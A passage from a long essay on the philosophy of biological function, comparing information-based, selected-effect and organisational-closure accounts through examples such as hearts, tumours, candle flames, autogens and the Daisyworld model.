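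This prediction is specific, and confirming the whole cycle would be impressive. Finding only graphene would be much weaker evidence, because acetylene can form graphene on a suitable surface whether or not the hydrogen is useful. If Dragonfly found no graphene, the law's supporters could reply that selection on Titan was too weak.

The astrobiologist Sara Walker, who helped develop a rival measure of complexity, told Quanta Magazine that she saw "no way to test it objectively". This is partly because calculating functional information requires knowing how well every possible configuration performs. Wong and colleagues concede that this isn't feasible for most complex evolving systems. Hazen said that it can't be done even for a single cell, but that an approximate idea is enough, just as engineers can steer spacecraft through the asteroid belt without calculating its motion exactly. The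 comparison seems weak, because astronomers can check a predicted orbit against the asteroid's observed position, but nobody has a way of observing a cell's functional information to check an estimate of it.

### Does a rock get a score?

A rock can have functional information. If one stone in eight on a beach is heavy enough to hold down a tent, each of those stones has 3 bits for that task. If one rockfall in a million leaves boulders jammed in an arch across a ravine, the arch has about 20 bits for spanning it. Even specialists choose different tasks for the same sort of object. Hazen and colleagues suggested in 2007 measuring how much energy sand ripples under flowing water dissipate, while Wong and colleagues suggested in 2023 measuring how much disturbance similar patterns withstand.

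Semantic information looks more promising for excluding rocks. Kolchinsky and Wolpert argue that swapping rocks between fields would barely change how many crumble within a year, so information has almost no value for a rock. They say the same of hurricanes over one hour, as long as each is moved to another warm sea. But birds that have hidden food for the winter are more likely to die if moved to a different forest.

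But rocks score higher over a longer period. Suppose that half of many sites are dry and have limestone boulders, while the other half are wet and have granite ones. Over 100,000 years, limestone dissolves in wet places, but every other combination lasts. All the boulders survive where they are. If someone swaps them at random, a quarter of them will be limestone boulders in wet places, and those will dissolve. The type of rock matches the climate perfectly, so the boulders have 1 bit of semantic information, just like the first bacterium, and scrambling it lowers their survival from 100% to 75%. Few people would conclude that the limestone has a function.

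One reply is that the boulders never responded to the climate. A second version of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, observed semantic information, includes only what a system picks up from its surroundings during the chosen period, so these boulders would score zero. That fits the suggestion in *Cells as the first data scientists* that minerals and hurricanes don't take in and use data as living things do. The drawback is that this version would also exclude the birds' memory of where they had already hidden their food.

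Both measures depend on choices that someone has to make before calculating anything:

| Choice | Semantic information | Functional information |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as the system | If the hidden food counts as part of the bird, its location is no longer information about the surroundings | The protocell's 1.34 bits are for one component, not the whole cell |
| Time span | The boulders score about 0 over a year and 1 bit over 100,000 years | How many minerals count as stable depends on how long they must last |
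| Task | Survival and low entropy can give different answers | A stone has 3 bits for holding down a tent and about 0 for lying on a beach |
| Baseline | Swapping hurricanes onto cold seas as well as warm ones would weaken some of them | A bff replicator has 25 bits or 16.5, depending on how often each byte occurs |

Sowinski and colleagues describe viability as coming from within the system, unlike a goal that an outsider assigns. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert wrote that the scientist chooses the viability function, though they hoped that researchers might one day derive it from a system's own dynamics. To make the other choices less arbitrary, they suggested searching for the system, time span and starting conditions that give the highest score. This might pick out organisms automatically, but a search over all time spans would also find the 100,000 years over which the boulders do well.

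Wong and colleagues argue that depending on context doesn't make functional information subjective, because anyone can state the context objectively. This is a fair point, since speed also depends on a choice of reference frame and is still a physical quantity. A passenger can be still relative to the train and moving relative to the track. But a physicist can convert one speed into the other, and neither is the passenger's real speed. Scores for different tasks can't be converted this way, and people do think that some tasks are what a thing is for. A kidney would get one score for filtering blood and another for serving as food, and the formula doesn't identify filtering blood as its function.

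## What makes a change a failure rather than a difference?

A kidney that stops filtering blood has failed, even if it is still good to eat, but one that filters well and tastes terrible has not. Each lacks a capacity that another kidney might have, so the capacity test can't explain why only the first is defective. We need a standard for what kidneys are supposed to do.

Physics doesn't obviously supply a standard for calling a change a failure rather than a difference. Suppose a worn part makes a thermostat hold a house at 30°C when the dial is set to 20°C. If someone opens a window, the furnace burns more fuel and brings the house back to 30°C. If we judge the thermostat only by the temperature it steers toward, its goal is now 30°C and it pursues that goal well. The philosopher Mark Bedau raised this problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good* for any theory that defines goals by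 what a system tends to return to. Such a theory implies that a defective system has a new goal, when we want to say that it is failing to reach its old one.

We can't identify failures just by comparing a thing with its own past, because losing a capacity isn't always a failure. A tadpole loses its gills as it turns into a frog, and nothing has gone wrong. And an embryo's heart that never starts beating has failed, even though it hasn't lost a capacity it once had.

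Another option is to compare a thing with others of its kind. Most hearts pump, so one that doesn't is abnormal. But Millikan (1989) pointed out in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that a typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate, even though that is what it is for. The philosopher Justin Garson, in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, discusses a more drastic case in which everyone's heart seizes up at once. Hearts that didn't pump would then be typical, so by this standard none would be defective. Christopher Boorse, who defended a standard of this kind, answered that we should measure what is typical over a long period, perhaps millennia. That deals with sudden, universal heart failure, but it makes the standard depend on history.

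Millikan thought that describing what a thing does "under normal conditions" also relies on history. A mouse tends to run from a cat, though not underwater or after swallowing cyanide. If normal conditions are the average conditions mice are in, then throwing every mouse but one into outer space would change what is normal for the remaining mouse. If they are the conditions in which a mouse would do best, they include a world without cats. She concluded that normal conditions must be something like those in which the ancestors of mice survived by behaving as they did.

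### Functions as selected effects

In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is to do F if X is there because it does F, and F is a result of X's being there. By this definition, holding up spectacles isn't a function of noses, because it isn't why people have them. But the definition also assigns functions to things that have none. *Functional explanation* gives the example of a pebble that props up a rock in a stream. Without the rock, the current would wash the pebble away. The pebble is there because it props up the rock, but nobody would say that propping up the rock is its function. The top boulder in an accidental arch also meets Wright's conditions, since it would have fallen long ago if it didn't hold the other boulders apart.

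Millikan's definition, first published in 1984, excludes the pebble and the boulder by requiring copying. Roughly, a thing has the function of doing F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, the copied features helped them do F, and it exists because they did F. No pebble is a copy of earlier pebbles that propped up rocks. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects*, first published in 1991, defends the selected-effect definition that came up in the genome dispute. Under that definition, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it.

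For the heart, the account goes like this:

1. Some earlier animals had hearts that pumped blood.
2. Their offspring inherited the tendency to grow such hearts.
3. Pumping blood helped these animals cope with their surroundings better than rivals whose hearts pumped less well.
4. They therefore left more offspring than their rivals did.
5. Animals have hearts today partly because of this, so pumping blood is what hearts are for.

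The same steps explain why the heart's sounds are not a function. Every ancestral heart that pumped also made sounds, and stopping a heart ends both, so breakage can't separate them. Selection can, because only the pumping caused the extra offspring. A silent heart that pumped would have kept our ancestors alive just as well. Heart sounds help doctors find faulty valves, but that benefit came too late to explain why hearts make them. If that benefit led people with more audible hearts to have more children for long enough, the sounds could acquire a function.

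None of the five steps depends on what a particular heart can do now. The account's main attraction is that a heart that has never pumped can still be defective, because the genes that built it can make it a copy of hearts that did pump. The bff program with damage near its end still copies itself, but its copies can't. Their loops are clearly defective under this account, because the copies exist as a result of earlier loops that worked.

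A new kind of tool has no ancestors from which to inherit a function, but Millikan also allows a thing to get its function from whatever produced it. A person makes a can opener to open cans, and Millikan holds that the human capacity to form such intentions has its own history of selection. So a can opener of a completely new design is for opening cans even if it has never worked. Likewise, a calculator that shows 5 for 2 + 2 after being dropped can be wrong because people made it to add correctly.

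Millikan accepted causal-role functions, but as an answer to a different question. Clouds function as rain-makers in the water cycle, but in her view they have no purpose. Her view differs sharply from that of Agüera y Arcas, who counts the clouds' contribution among the functions that hold the living world together.

### Is a defective heart still a heart?

The philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies argued in 2000 that selected-effect theories can't explain malfunction. Selection favoured hearts that could pump. If that ability defines the selected type, a heart that can't pump isn't a member of the type, so it isn't supposed to pump and its inability to do so isn't a malfunction.

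The argument is weakest for hearts that used to work. A heart that stops in middle age once had the ability that selection favoured, and the account doesn't require it to keep that ability to remain a heart. Hearts with a defect from birth are a harder case. One reply is to define the type by descent and development, without requiring success. In Holt–Oram syndrome, mutations in the gene TBX5 often leave a hole in the wall between the left and right sides of the heart. The heart still grows in nearly the same way as the hearts of the patient's ancestors, so by this definition it is a heart, while a shapeless lump of tissue in the chest would not be. There is no sharp line between the two, but that seems tolerable, since a doctor might be equally unsure whether to call something a malformed heart.

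This reply doesn't answer Davies's deeper worry about why the fact that something spread in the past should set a standard for its descendants. A defender can answer that calling a heart defective means only that it can't do the thing that explains why there are hearts. On this view, a failure is a difference from the ancestors whose success explains why the thing exists. That is enough for biologists who want to sort diseased organs from healthy ones, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks that a failing heart has gone wrong in some further sense.

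### Things without a history

When the first replicator appears in a soup of random programs, its copying loop has no selected-effect function, because selection hasn't yet favoured anything. Under Millikan's rough definition, the loop has a function in the first copy, since that copy exists because its parent copied itself. Stricter versions of the account also require the loop to have outcompeted alternatives, so it gains a function somewhat later, as replicators displace other programs.

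Either way, Agüera y Arcas can't combine this account with his claim that selection favoured purpose from the beginning. If selection gives things their purposes, it can't have started by favouring things that already had them. At the start, it favoured copying. He could say instead that selection began to produce purposes almost as soon as there were replicators, which fits the bff experiments well.

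James Barham made a related complaint about selection in general in Evolution and Cognition in 2000. Selection needs some variants to have an advantage, and he thought it would be circular to explain that advantage by their greater reproduction. In his view, selected traits must already function well in an engineer's sense, and selection doesn't explain what functioning well is. A defender of the selection account can accept much of this. Blood carried oxygen to muscles before selection favoured better hearts, and physiology explains why that helped. The question is whether helping was already a function or only became one through its consequences.

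In Garson's example, a mutation happens to protect a flour beetle from a pesticide. Some philosophers find it natural to say that the mutation has a function the first time it saves a beetle. Garson prefers to call this a lucky accident. Both sides agree on everything that happened to the beetle, and that its descendants' resistance will have a function once selection has spread it.

The same disagreement is more striking with a whole person. Millikan imagined molecules coming together by chance to form an exact double of her reader. The double's heart pumps blood, but it isn't a copy of any earlier heart, so on her account pumping isn't its function. If it stopped, the double would die, but no part of the double would have malfunctioned. If the double had children, their hearts would have functions, even if they were no different from the double's.

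Many people take this as a refutation. Millikan replied that she was trying to discover what functions are, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and was not describing how people use the word. In her view, the double's heart is like fool's gold, which can deceive someone who understands the word "gold". Complex, well-organised parts are a sign of function, just as red litmus paper is a sign of acid, but turning litmus red isn't what acidity is. She added that nothing remotely as complex as the double has ever come about without the right kind of history, so in practice the sign is always reliable.

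This would suit the breakage test well, as long as the test serves only as evidence. An observer who breaks a kidney can be practically certain that it has a history of selection, because chance could never have assembled it. But random draws also produce working replicators in bff, so an observer who breaks a short copying loop there can be much less certain.

In *A Functional Naturalism*, Nguyen gives a less far-fetched example than the double, a cell called Eve that is the first scientists build entirely from non-living molecules. Eve has parts that take in energy, parts that store information and a membrane that holds everything together. Eve would die without the parts that take in energy, so Nguyen thinks supplying energy is their biological function, even though Eve has no ancestors.

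One could answer that these parts get their function from the scientists' intentions, as a watch does. So Nguyen adds an expert who, after a blow to the head, confuses the parts that supply energy with the parts that store information, but still assembles an exact duplicate of Eve. The energy-supplying parts seem to have the same function as before, though their maker intended them to do something else. Someone who accepts Millikan's verdict on the double can give the same verdict here, but it is less comfortable when applied to a cell that laboratories may really build. The intuition that whatever keeps a living thing alive is for keeping it alive doesn't depend on science-fiction cases. Accounts that base norms on how an organism maintains itself in the present start from that intuition.

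Biologists also assign functions without knowing any history of selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes William Harvey describing the heart's function in 1616, more than two centuries before Darwin's theory. Millikan finds this no more puzzling than people recognising water before anyone knew its formula. Neander disagreed with her about method, and argued that the account can be defended as an analysis of the concept biologists use. Whichever is right, a biologist can have good evidence that a trait has a function without knowing what gives it that function.

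Garson replies that the rival theories also rely on history, even if their supporters don't notice. Someone who says that a polar bear's thick fur is for the conditions of its "natural habitat" means the icy Arctic, and will still mean that for a while after the ice has melted. Garson points out a different problem with explaining malfunction by what an investigator wants from a part. People might prefer not to need sleep, but needing it isn't a malfunction.

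### Tumours and selfish genes

History may provide a standard, but it can provide several that conflict. In chronic myeloid leukaemia, two chromosomes have swapped pieces, producing an abnormal protein, BCR-ABL, that keeps blood cells dividing. The drug imatinib blocks this protein, and in most patients the leukaemia cells dwindle. By the breakage test, BCR-ABL has a function, because disabling it stops the cells from copying themselves. Sometimes a leukaemia cell has a mutation that prevents the drug from binding to the protein. Its descendants multiply while the others die, so the altered protein is there because it keeps the drug out. By any ordinary reading of the definition, keeping the drug out is a selected effect, even though it may kill the patient.

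The same change can be a failure by one standard and a success by another. The gene TP53 helps stop cells with damaged DNA from dividing, and about half of human cancers have a mutation in it. A cell that has lost this control is defective as part of a body, but its descendants can multiply more freely as a tumour, much as Spiegelman's RNA could after losing the genes for infecting bacteria.

Conflicts of this kind also arise inside healthy animals. An ordinary gene that a mouse carries on one of a pair of chromosomes passes to half of its offspring. In males, a group of linked genes called the *t* haplotype often passes to 90% or more of the offspring, because it impairs the sperm that don't carry it. But males with two copies are sterile, and some combinations kill the embryo.

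A little arithmetic shows how a gene can spread while harming its carriers. Let k be the share of a carrier's offspring that inherit the gene, and let c be the fraction of offspring that the carrier loses because of it. While the gene is rare, its number of copies changes in each generation, compared with an ordinary gene, by a factor of

R = 2k(1 − c).

For an ordinary harmless gene, k is ½ and c is 0, so R is 1. If k is 0.9 and c is 0.3, R is 1.26, so the gene spreads by 26% a generation even though its carriers have 30% fewer young. With k at 0.9, the gene would spread as long as c was below about 0.44.

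Some versions of the selected-effect account avoid the clash by counting only effects that helped whole organisms to reproduce. Cheating in sperm is then not a function of anything. But selection did favour the cheating, so these versions exclude it only by defining function in terms of the whole mouse's reproduction.

Two functions can oppose each other without contradiction. A lion's teeth are for killing zebras and a zebra's legs are for getting away from lions, and biologists don't have to decide which animal is right. Tumours are harder because a cancerous cell belongs to both the body and the tumour. To say simply that the cell has malfunctioned, we need a reason to judge it as part of the body rather than as part of the tumour.

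Agüera y Arcas's argument suggests ranking purposes by persistence. Most tumours die with the patient, so a body that might have lasted eighty years would outrank a tumour that lasts five. But one kind of canine tumour spreads from dog to dog during mating, and its cells have been dividing for thousands of years. It outlasts any dog it grows on, but not dogs as a species. Similarly, the *t* haplotype outlasts any mouse but not mice in general. The ranking therefore depends on what we choose to compare. Even a settled ranking would show only which lasts longer, and that isn't a reason to favour it. Doctors treat bacterial infections even though bacteria have been around far longer than people.

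Asking which party depends on the other seems more promising. A tumour needs the body's blood supply, while the body would do better without the tumour. This fits Agüera y Arcas's picture of organs that supply one another's needs and explains why a tumour isn't an organ, but not why the body's purposes should take priority. People depend on ocean plankton for part of their oxygen, and the plankton could live without people, but we don't conclude that human purposes have gone wrong.

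### Does the end have to be good for something?

Bedau thinks all such accounts leave out value. He starts with a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom whichever way someone pushes it. The marble behaves as if it had a goal, but it doesn't have one. Adding complexity doesn't give a system a goal either. He imagines a pendulum that hangs on a rubber band from a balloon, above a magnet, and no matter how many such parts he adds, it still isn't trying to come to rest.

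Bedau then puts the marble and bowl inside an imaginary animal, as an organ of balance. The marble rolls exactly as it did before, but now its return to the bottom serves a purpose. He explains that the marble's return now benefits something, because the animal is better off if it can keep its balance.

The example doesn't settle the matter, because an organ of balance would normally also have a history of selection, which could explain its purpose equally well. To separate the two explanations, we need a case of selection without benefit. *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?* (Bedau 1991) describes such a case, which Nguyen recounts. In a lifeless world, crystals vary, grow and break into pieces that seed more crystals, and some variants spread at the expense of others. Bedau thinks nothing in this world has a purpose, even though natural selection is at work. Nguyen notes that a defender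 of the selected-effect account could exclude the crystals by requiring functions to belong to living things. But then selection alone would no longer be enough to give things purposes, and the defender would have to explain why life makes the difference.

Another option is to accept that crystals can have functions. In *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, Babcock (2023) argues that philosophers have repeatedly tried and failed to keep functions out of the inanimate world, and that they should stop trying. He thinks minerals can have functions and that even a ball in a bowl is slightly goal-directed, though less so than a bacterium swimming toward food, because the ball has less room to stray from its path and return. This view avoids drawing an arbitrary border around life. But ranking systems by how goal-directed they are doesn't help to identify failure, because a thermostat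 that holds a house at the wrong temperature can be just as good at returning the house to that temperature as a working thermostat is at returning it to the right one.

For Bedau, X is good for Y only if Y has interests of its own, these don't depend on anyone else's interest in Y, and X promotes or is part of them. Water is good for a plant in this sense, even though the plant presumably wants nothing. A whirlpool in a draining bath also needs a continual supply of water to last, but Bedau says the water isn't good for it, because a whirlpool can't be better or worse off.

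If Bedau is right about the whirlpool, persistence isn't a benefit in itself, so the argument from thermodynamics can't establish that something has a purpose just by showing that it contributes to dynamic stability. Critics may suspect that explaining purpose in terms of benefit is circular, since some philosophers explain what is good for a living thing by its natural functions. Bedau replied that the ideas of function and good might still clarify each other, and that there are other ways to explain what is good.

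His view makes some sense of the hard cases. It is hard to see how the *t* haplotype, a stretch of DNA, could be better or worse off, so its cheating would have a selected effect but no purpose. A leukaemia cell is a less clear case. If a bacterium has interests, a cell that feeds, repairs itself and divides may have them too, and then BCR-ABL is good for the cell and bad for the patient. Appealing to value doesn't remove that conflict, but it explains why it is a conflict and not just two processes interfering with each other.

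Much then depends on which things have interests. Bedau thought that people, other animals and plants seem to have them, while stones and solar systems don't. He acknowledged that explaining why would take a theory of value, which he didn't provide. The programs in bff are a difficult case for such a theory. A 64-byte replicator that takes over the soup has done well by the standard of copying, but it is hard to name any other way things could go well or badly for it.

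## Why would a heart have a function and a candle flame none?

A bff replicator makes copies of itself, whereas a candle flame can burn for hours without lighting anything else. Yet the flame helps keep itself burning. Its heat melts the wax at the top of the candle, and the liquid climbs the wick as water climbs a paper towel. More heat turns the liquid into vapour, which is what burns. Hot gas rises from the flame, so fresh air flows in underneath and brings oxygen. Burning a gram of wax releases roughly 43,000 joules, while melting and vaporising the next gram takes between 1,000 and 1,500, so the flame has to return only about 3% of its heat to its fuel. A match supplies that heat at the start, and the flame supplies it afterwards.

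A hurricane also keeps itself going. It draws in air that has picked up water vapour from a warm sea. As the air rises it cools, and the vapour condenses into rain. Each gram of vapour that condenses in a kilogram of air warms that air by about 2.5°C, so the air keeps rising and the pressure beneath it falls. More air rushes in, and the stronger wind makes seawater evaporate faster.

A candle flame and a hurricane both pass the capacity test. Pinching the wick puts out the flame, and a hurricane that moves over land loses its supply of vapour and weakens. Unlike the jammed boulders, they also have dynamic stability.

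The chemist Ilya Prigogine called such things dissipative structures, meaning ordered patterns that form and last only while energy flows through them. The standard laboratory example is a shallow layer of liquid on a hot plate. When the plate is only slightly warmer than the liquid's surface, heat passes upward and nothing visible happens. Above a certain difference in temperature, the liquid starts to circulate in a honeycomb of cells, each with billions of molecules moving together. The second law allows this because the order lasts only as long as heat flows from hot to cold. But few people would say a flame's updraught is for bringing in oxygen the way a heart is for pumping blood.

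### Parts that produce one another

Kant's definition of a natural purpose suggests what the flame lacks. In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), he required that the parts of such a thing be possible only through their relation to the whole, and that they produce one another. A watch meets only the first requirement, because one wheel moves another but doesn't make it, and the watch can't replace a lost wheel. A tree meets both, because it grows its leaves and they feed it in turn, so it will die if it loses them too often. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) quote this definition and connect it with their own view of organisms.

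Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, point out that a rock's parts don't dissolve when it breaks, and that a computer's components survive when someone takes it apart. But a kidney's cells soon die outside the body unless someone cools them or supplies what they need, because the rest of the body was keeping them alive. Checking whether the parts survive separation distinguishes rocks from kidneys better than counting the halves does.

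Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, turned the idea into a definition. An organisational function is the contribution that a part makes to maintaining the system that in turn maintains the part. A trait has such a function if it meets three conditions:

1. It contributes to maintaining the system's organisation.
2. That organisation produces and maintains the trait.
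3. The system makes distinct parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart meets all three conditions. By moving blood, it helps feed cells, remove their waste and keep the body's temperature steady. The body builds and maintains the heart, and it also makes lungs, kidneys and bones, which contribute in other ways. According to Mossio and colleagues, a flame fails the third condition. It contains many kinds of molecule, but they all combine into a single pattern, so there are no separate contributions.

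| Case | Contributes to the system? | Does the system maintain it? | Are there distinct parts? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working heart | Yes | Yes | Yes | Has a function |
| Heart that has just stopped | No | Yes, briefly | Yes | Malfunctions |
| Oxygen in the air | Yes | No | Yes | Useful, but has no function |
| Updraught of a flame | Yes | Yes | No | Has no function |

On this account, a part can have a function even if the organism could survive without it. People can live without sight, but a sighted person finds food and avoids danger partly by seeing. Mossio and colleagues call this person's way of staying alive a "regime of self-maintenance". The eyes have a function because this regime depends on them, and losing sight forces the person into a different one.

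This also leads them to disagree with most philosophers about noses. The nose's primary function is to warm and moisten air, because even the most basic human way of living depends on that. But they allow that it may have the secondary function of holding up spectacles, in a more complex way of living that includes opticians. They say the same of heart sounds, which help doctors diagnose patients. Someone who thinks a theory of function must exclude such benefits will see this as a flaw in the account.

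### What the heart depends on

"Maintains" is a loose word, and many loops in nature could seem to satisfy it. Seawater evaporates, forms clouds, falls as rain and runs back to the sea, so each stage leads back to itself. Montévil and Mossio exclude such loops by distinguishing processes from constraints. A process is a change, such as a chemical reaction. C is a constraint on the process A → B, over a period τ, if

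- A → B happens differently with C than without it, and
- the features of C that make this difference stay the same over τ.

An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up, because it comes out unchanged. Montévil and Mossio argue that the heart's architecture is also a constraint, because its chambers, the fibres in its muscle cells and the tissue that carries its electrical signal stay almost the same over one beat. The heart seems to be an exception because it gives up energy to the blood, but they count the muscle's chemical energy as part of the process, which turns it into the motion of blood.

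They don't stay the same for ever, because the heart's proteins break down and its cells have to build new ones. In this slower process, the heart's structure is a product, and the constraints include ribosomes. One constraint depends on another when the second guides a process that makes or repairs the first. A set of constraints has closure if each of them depends directly on another in the set and helps to generate another. The set must also form one system that can't be split into two closed ones. Here is a simplified part of the heart's loop:

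| Constraint | What it guides | Time this takes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart's architecture | Chemical energy into moving blood | About a second | Ribosomes that build new muscle proteins |
| Thin walls of the lungs | Oxygen from air into blood | Under a second | Blood that the heart sends to lung tissue |
| Ribosomes in heart cells | Amino acids into proteins | Minutes to hours | Cells that stay alive on oxygen from the lungs |

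The water cycle has no such closure. Clouds, rain and rivers are successive states of the same water, and none of them constrains how another is made. The Sun and the shape of the ground guide the cycle, but Montévil and Mossio treat them as external conditions. Clouds therefore have no function in the water cycle, contrary to what Agüera y Arcas says. A candle's wick is like the ground, since it guides the wax but the flame didn't make it.

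### What a system must do to continue

Mossio and colleagues also use closure to explain why a heart is *supposed* to pump. An organism exists only because of its own activity, so it must behave in certain ways or cease to exist. Its organisation maintains the heart and depends on the heart's pumping. Pumping is therefore a standard for the heart that comes from the system itself, not from an observer's interests. A heart fails to meet this standard if it stops pumping, but not if it tastes bad.

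The "must" here is conditional, in that the body dies if blood stops moving. A flame must also stay hot or it goes out. In 2009, Mossio and colleagues accepted that flames have goals and norms in this minimal sense, though a flame's parts have no functions. Bedau would object that going out isn't bad for a flame. Someone who agrees with him will think the account identifies what an organism needs to continue but doesn't explain why continuing is a standard of success.

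Another difficulty is that the standard doesn't always come from the individual. Someone blind from birth has a way of living that never depended on sight, so nothing in that person's organisation requires working eyes. To say that the eyes malfunction, Mossio and colleagues have to compare the person with other human beings. They need a reason to place the person in that class and to count seeing as one of its standards. They could appeal to a shared history, but they meant to find the standard in present organisation.

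In other cases, relying on the present is an advantage. The heart of Millikan's accidental double has no selected-effect function, because the double has no ancestors. By 2016, Mossio and Saborido, in *Functions, organization and etiology*, required only that the organisation maintain the trait, not that it also produce it. The double's body maintains its heart, so pumping is the heart's function. The parts that supply energy to Eve, the artificial cell, would have a function for the same reason. But a trait that once helped and no longer contributes has lost its function on this account, even if selection is the reason it exists.

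### Two processes that keep each other from running down

A cell has a huge number of mutually dependent constraints. Terrence Deacon, an anthropologist at the University of California, Berkeley, imagined a system with only two main processes in *Incomplete Nature* (2012). He called it an autogen, and it works like this:

1. Two kinds of catalyst speed up each other's formation, so both multiply while their ingredients last.
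2. Their reactions also produce molecules that fit together into a closed shell, as a virus's proteins do.
3. Shells form most easily where these molecules are concentrated, which is near the catalysts, so a shell tends to trap some catalysts inside.
4. Once the shell closes, no ingredients can get in and the reactions stop.
5. If something cracks the shell where ingredients are plentiful, the catalysts start working again and produce material for a new shell. If two shells form around catalysts, there are two autogens.

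Either process would soon end without the other. The catalysts would drift apart, and shells would stop forming when the shell molecules ran out. When the processes occur together, the shell keeps the catalysts close and the catalysts supply more shell molecules. A flame has no comparable protection, because it burns the wax it depends on until none is left.

In Montévil and Mossio's terms, the shell is a constraint on diffusion, the catalysts are constraints on chemical reactions, and each depends on the other. An autogen might therefore be close to the simplest thing whose parts have organisational functions. It also complicates the breakage test, because cracking the shell allows the autogen to rebuild and multiply. Destroying all the catalysts would do more harm, though a closed autogen would look the same afterwards.

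Deacon's model is a thought experiment and doesn't show that chemistry readily produces autogens. It's also debatable whether a closed autogen maintains itself, since it lasts by doing nothing, like a statue. In *Über Leben*, Poledna (2025) defends the related view that life begins when self-organising processes constrain one another and so actively maintain their own organisation.

### Does reproduction bring history back?

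Sperm are a problem for the organisational account. A donkey's body makes sperm, but the sperm don't help keep that donkey alive, so they fail the first condition. Artiga and Martínez, in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, add the example of the calls greylag geese use to stop their goslings from trying to fly too soon. These calls help the goslings but not the parent.

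In *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) replied that the relevant system is larger than one animal. Parent and offspring have the same organisation and together form a system that outlasts either of them. Sperm help maintain this system, which produces more sperm.

Artiga and Martínez think this reply gives up what was distinctive about the account. A donkey's own sperm can't have helped to produce it. Its father's sperm did, and earlier sperm produced the father. So saying that the larger system maintains sperm means that this donkey has sperm because sperm helped its ancestors to reproduce, which is very close to what Millikan would say.

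Mossio and Saborido answered that closure is a pattern of dependence that must be described without reference to time. Even in a single animal, the heart supports the lungs, then the lungs support the heart, and then the heart supports the lungs again. Strictly, this is a chain of events, which becomes a circle only when we treat the earlier and later heart as the same heart. They argue that we can also treat similar parts in parents and offspring as the same part.

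The reply works better for hearts than for sperm. A heart remains the same organ from one minute to the next because the body keeps it in repair. A donkey's sperm resemble its father's because the donkey inherited the genes for making them, so the account does seem to depend on copying in this case. But it still doesn't need selection. If all donkeys had always been identical, there would have been no selection among them, and their sperm could have an organisational function but not a selected-effect function on the stricter definitions.

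### Does the account admit too much?

Garson (2017) argues in *Against Organizational Functions* that the account is too liberal and that three attempts to restrict it fail. Babcock reports one of his examples, panic disorder. Fear of another attack can cause a racing heart and breathlessness, which can bring on the attack. The disorder therefore helps to maintain itself, but it would be strange to call this a function.

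Defenders can reply that the disorder maintains itself without helping to maintain the person. But Mossio and colleagues also allow a trait to have a function if a *specific* organisation would not exist without it, even though the person could live in some other way. Someone who has arranged their life around avoiding attacks has such an organisation, so the 2009 wording, taken literally, might give panic disorder a function. Requiring the trait to help the person stay alive would exclude most cases, but not one in which the disorder happened to keep someone away from danger.

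The flame may also be less simple than the account assumes. In his Christmas lectures on the candle, the physicist Michael Faraday described how the updraught cools the outer edge of the wax while the flame melts the middle. This leaves a solid rim that keeps the liquid fuel from running down the side. The rim is a distinct structure that the flame helps to shape, and it hardly changes in the few seconds that wax takes to reach the flame, so it looks like a constraint. A defender of the account could object that the flame only carves material the candle-maker supplied, but a body also builds its heart from material it takes in from outside.

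Montévil and Mossio say that closure calls for a "yes or no" answer, while Babcock thinks that teleology and function come in degrees. These positions could be partly compatible, since a loop may either close or not, yet the number of parts in it can vary enormously. A candle with a rim might then barely qualify, with far fewer parts in its loop than a bacterium has. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, consider closure outside biology highly unlikely, though they accept that simpler kinds of self-determination remain controversial.

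### Quartz and rocks on a beach

Babcock starts with selection instead of self-maintenance. When waves grind the rocks on a beach together, soft ones wear away and hard ones last longer. If selection can work through survival alone, without reproduction, then it favours hardness, and being hard is a function of the rocks. Garson tried to avoid this conclusion by arguing that the rocks interact too little to form a population. Babcock cites a reply by the philosopher Pierrick Bourrat, who uses Darwin's example of plants at the edge of a desert. Drought can favour one plant over another even if the two never interact.

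Babcock also gives the example of quartz, whose crystal structure changes at 573°C. He thinks the change is functional for quartz because it remains quartz, while some other minerals break down under such conditions. But whether it remains quartz depends on what mineralogists decided to call quartz. At about 870°C the same compound can turn into a different crystal, which they call tridymite. If they had also given the form above 573°C its own name, we would say that quartz is destroyed at that temperature.

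The geologist Minik Rosing raised another difficulty in 2008. Minerals don't depend on inherited information, so the same mineral will form again whenever the right conditions return. Earlier hearts are part of the reason there are hearts now, which usually isn't true of quartz.

### Daisyworld and the Earth

Agüera y Arcas also rejects a sharp boundary between living and nonliving things. In the Antikythera text, he writes that evolution resembles a physical law and applies to everything, alive or not. He includes the whole Earth among the things that maintain themselves, and a model called Daisyworld shows how a planet might do this.

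Lynn Margulis and the chemist James Lovelock had proposed in the 1970s that living things help to keep the Earth habitable, an idea known as the Gaia hypothesis. Critics objected that planets don't reproduce, so natural selection couldn't have produced a planet that regulates itself. In 1983, Andrew Watson and Lovelock responded with an imaginary planet on which only black and white daisies grow. Black daisies reflect 25% of sunlight, white ones reflect 75% and bare ground reflects 50%. Both kinds grow at a rate that depends on their own temperature T:

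β(T) = 1 − 0.003265 (22.5 − T)².

Growth is fastest at 22.5°C and stops at about 5°C and 40°C. If x is the share of the planet that is bare, each kind spreads when xβ(T) is greater than its death rate of 0.3 and shrinks when it is less.

When both kinds hold steady, they must have the same β. In the model, black patches are 10°C warmer than white ones, so the two settle at equal distances from the best temperature, at 27.5°C and 17.5°C. They stay there as the Sun brightens, but white daisies gradually replace black ones and the planet reflects more light. Watson and Lovelock's constants give these results:

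| Sunlight (standard = 1) | Black daisies | White daisies | Planet with daisies | Bare planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 67% of the ground | Almost none | 26°C | 5°C |
| 1.00 | 27% | 40% | 22°C | 27°C |
| 1.36 | Almost none | 67% | 19°C | 51°C |

At standard sunlight, each kind of daisy also covers more ground when the other is present. Alone, black daisies would cover about 15% of the ground and white ones about 35%.

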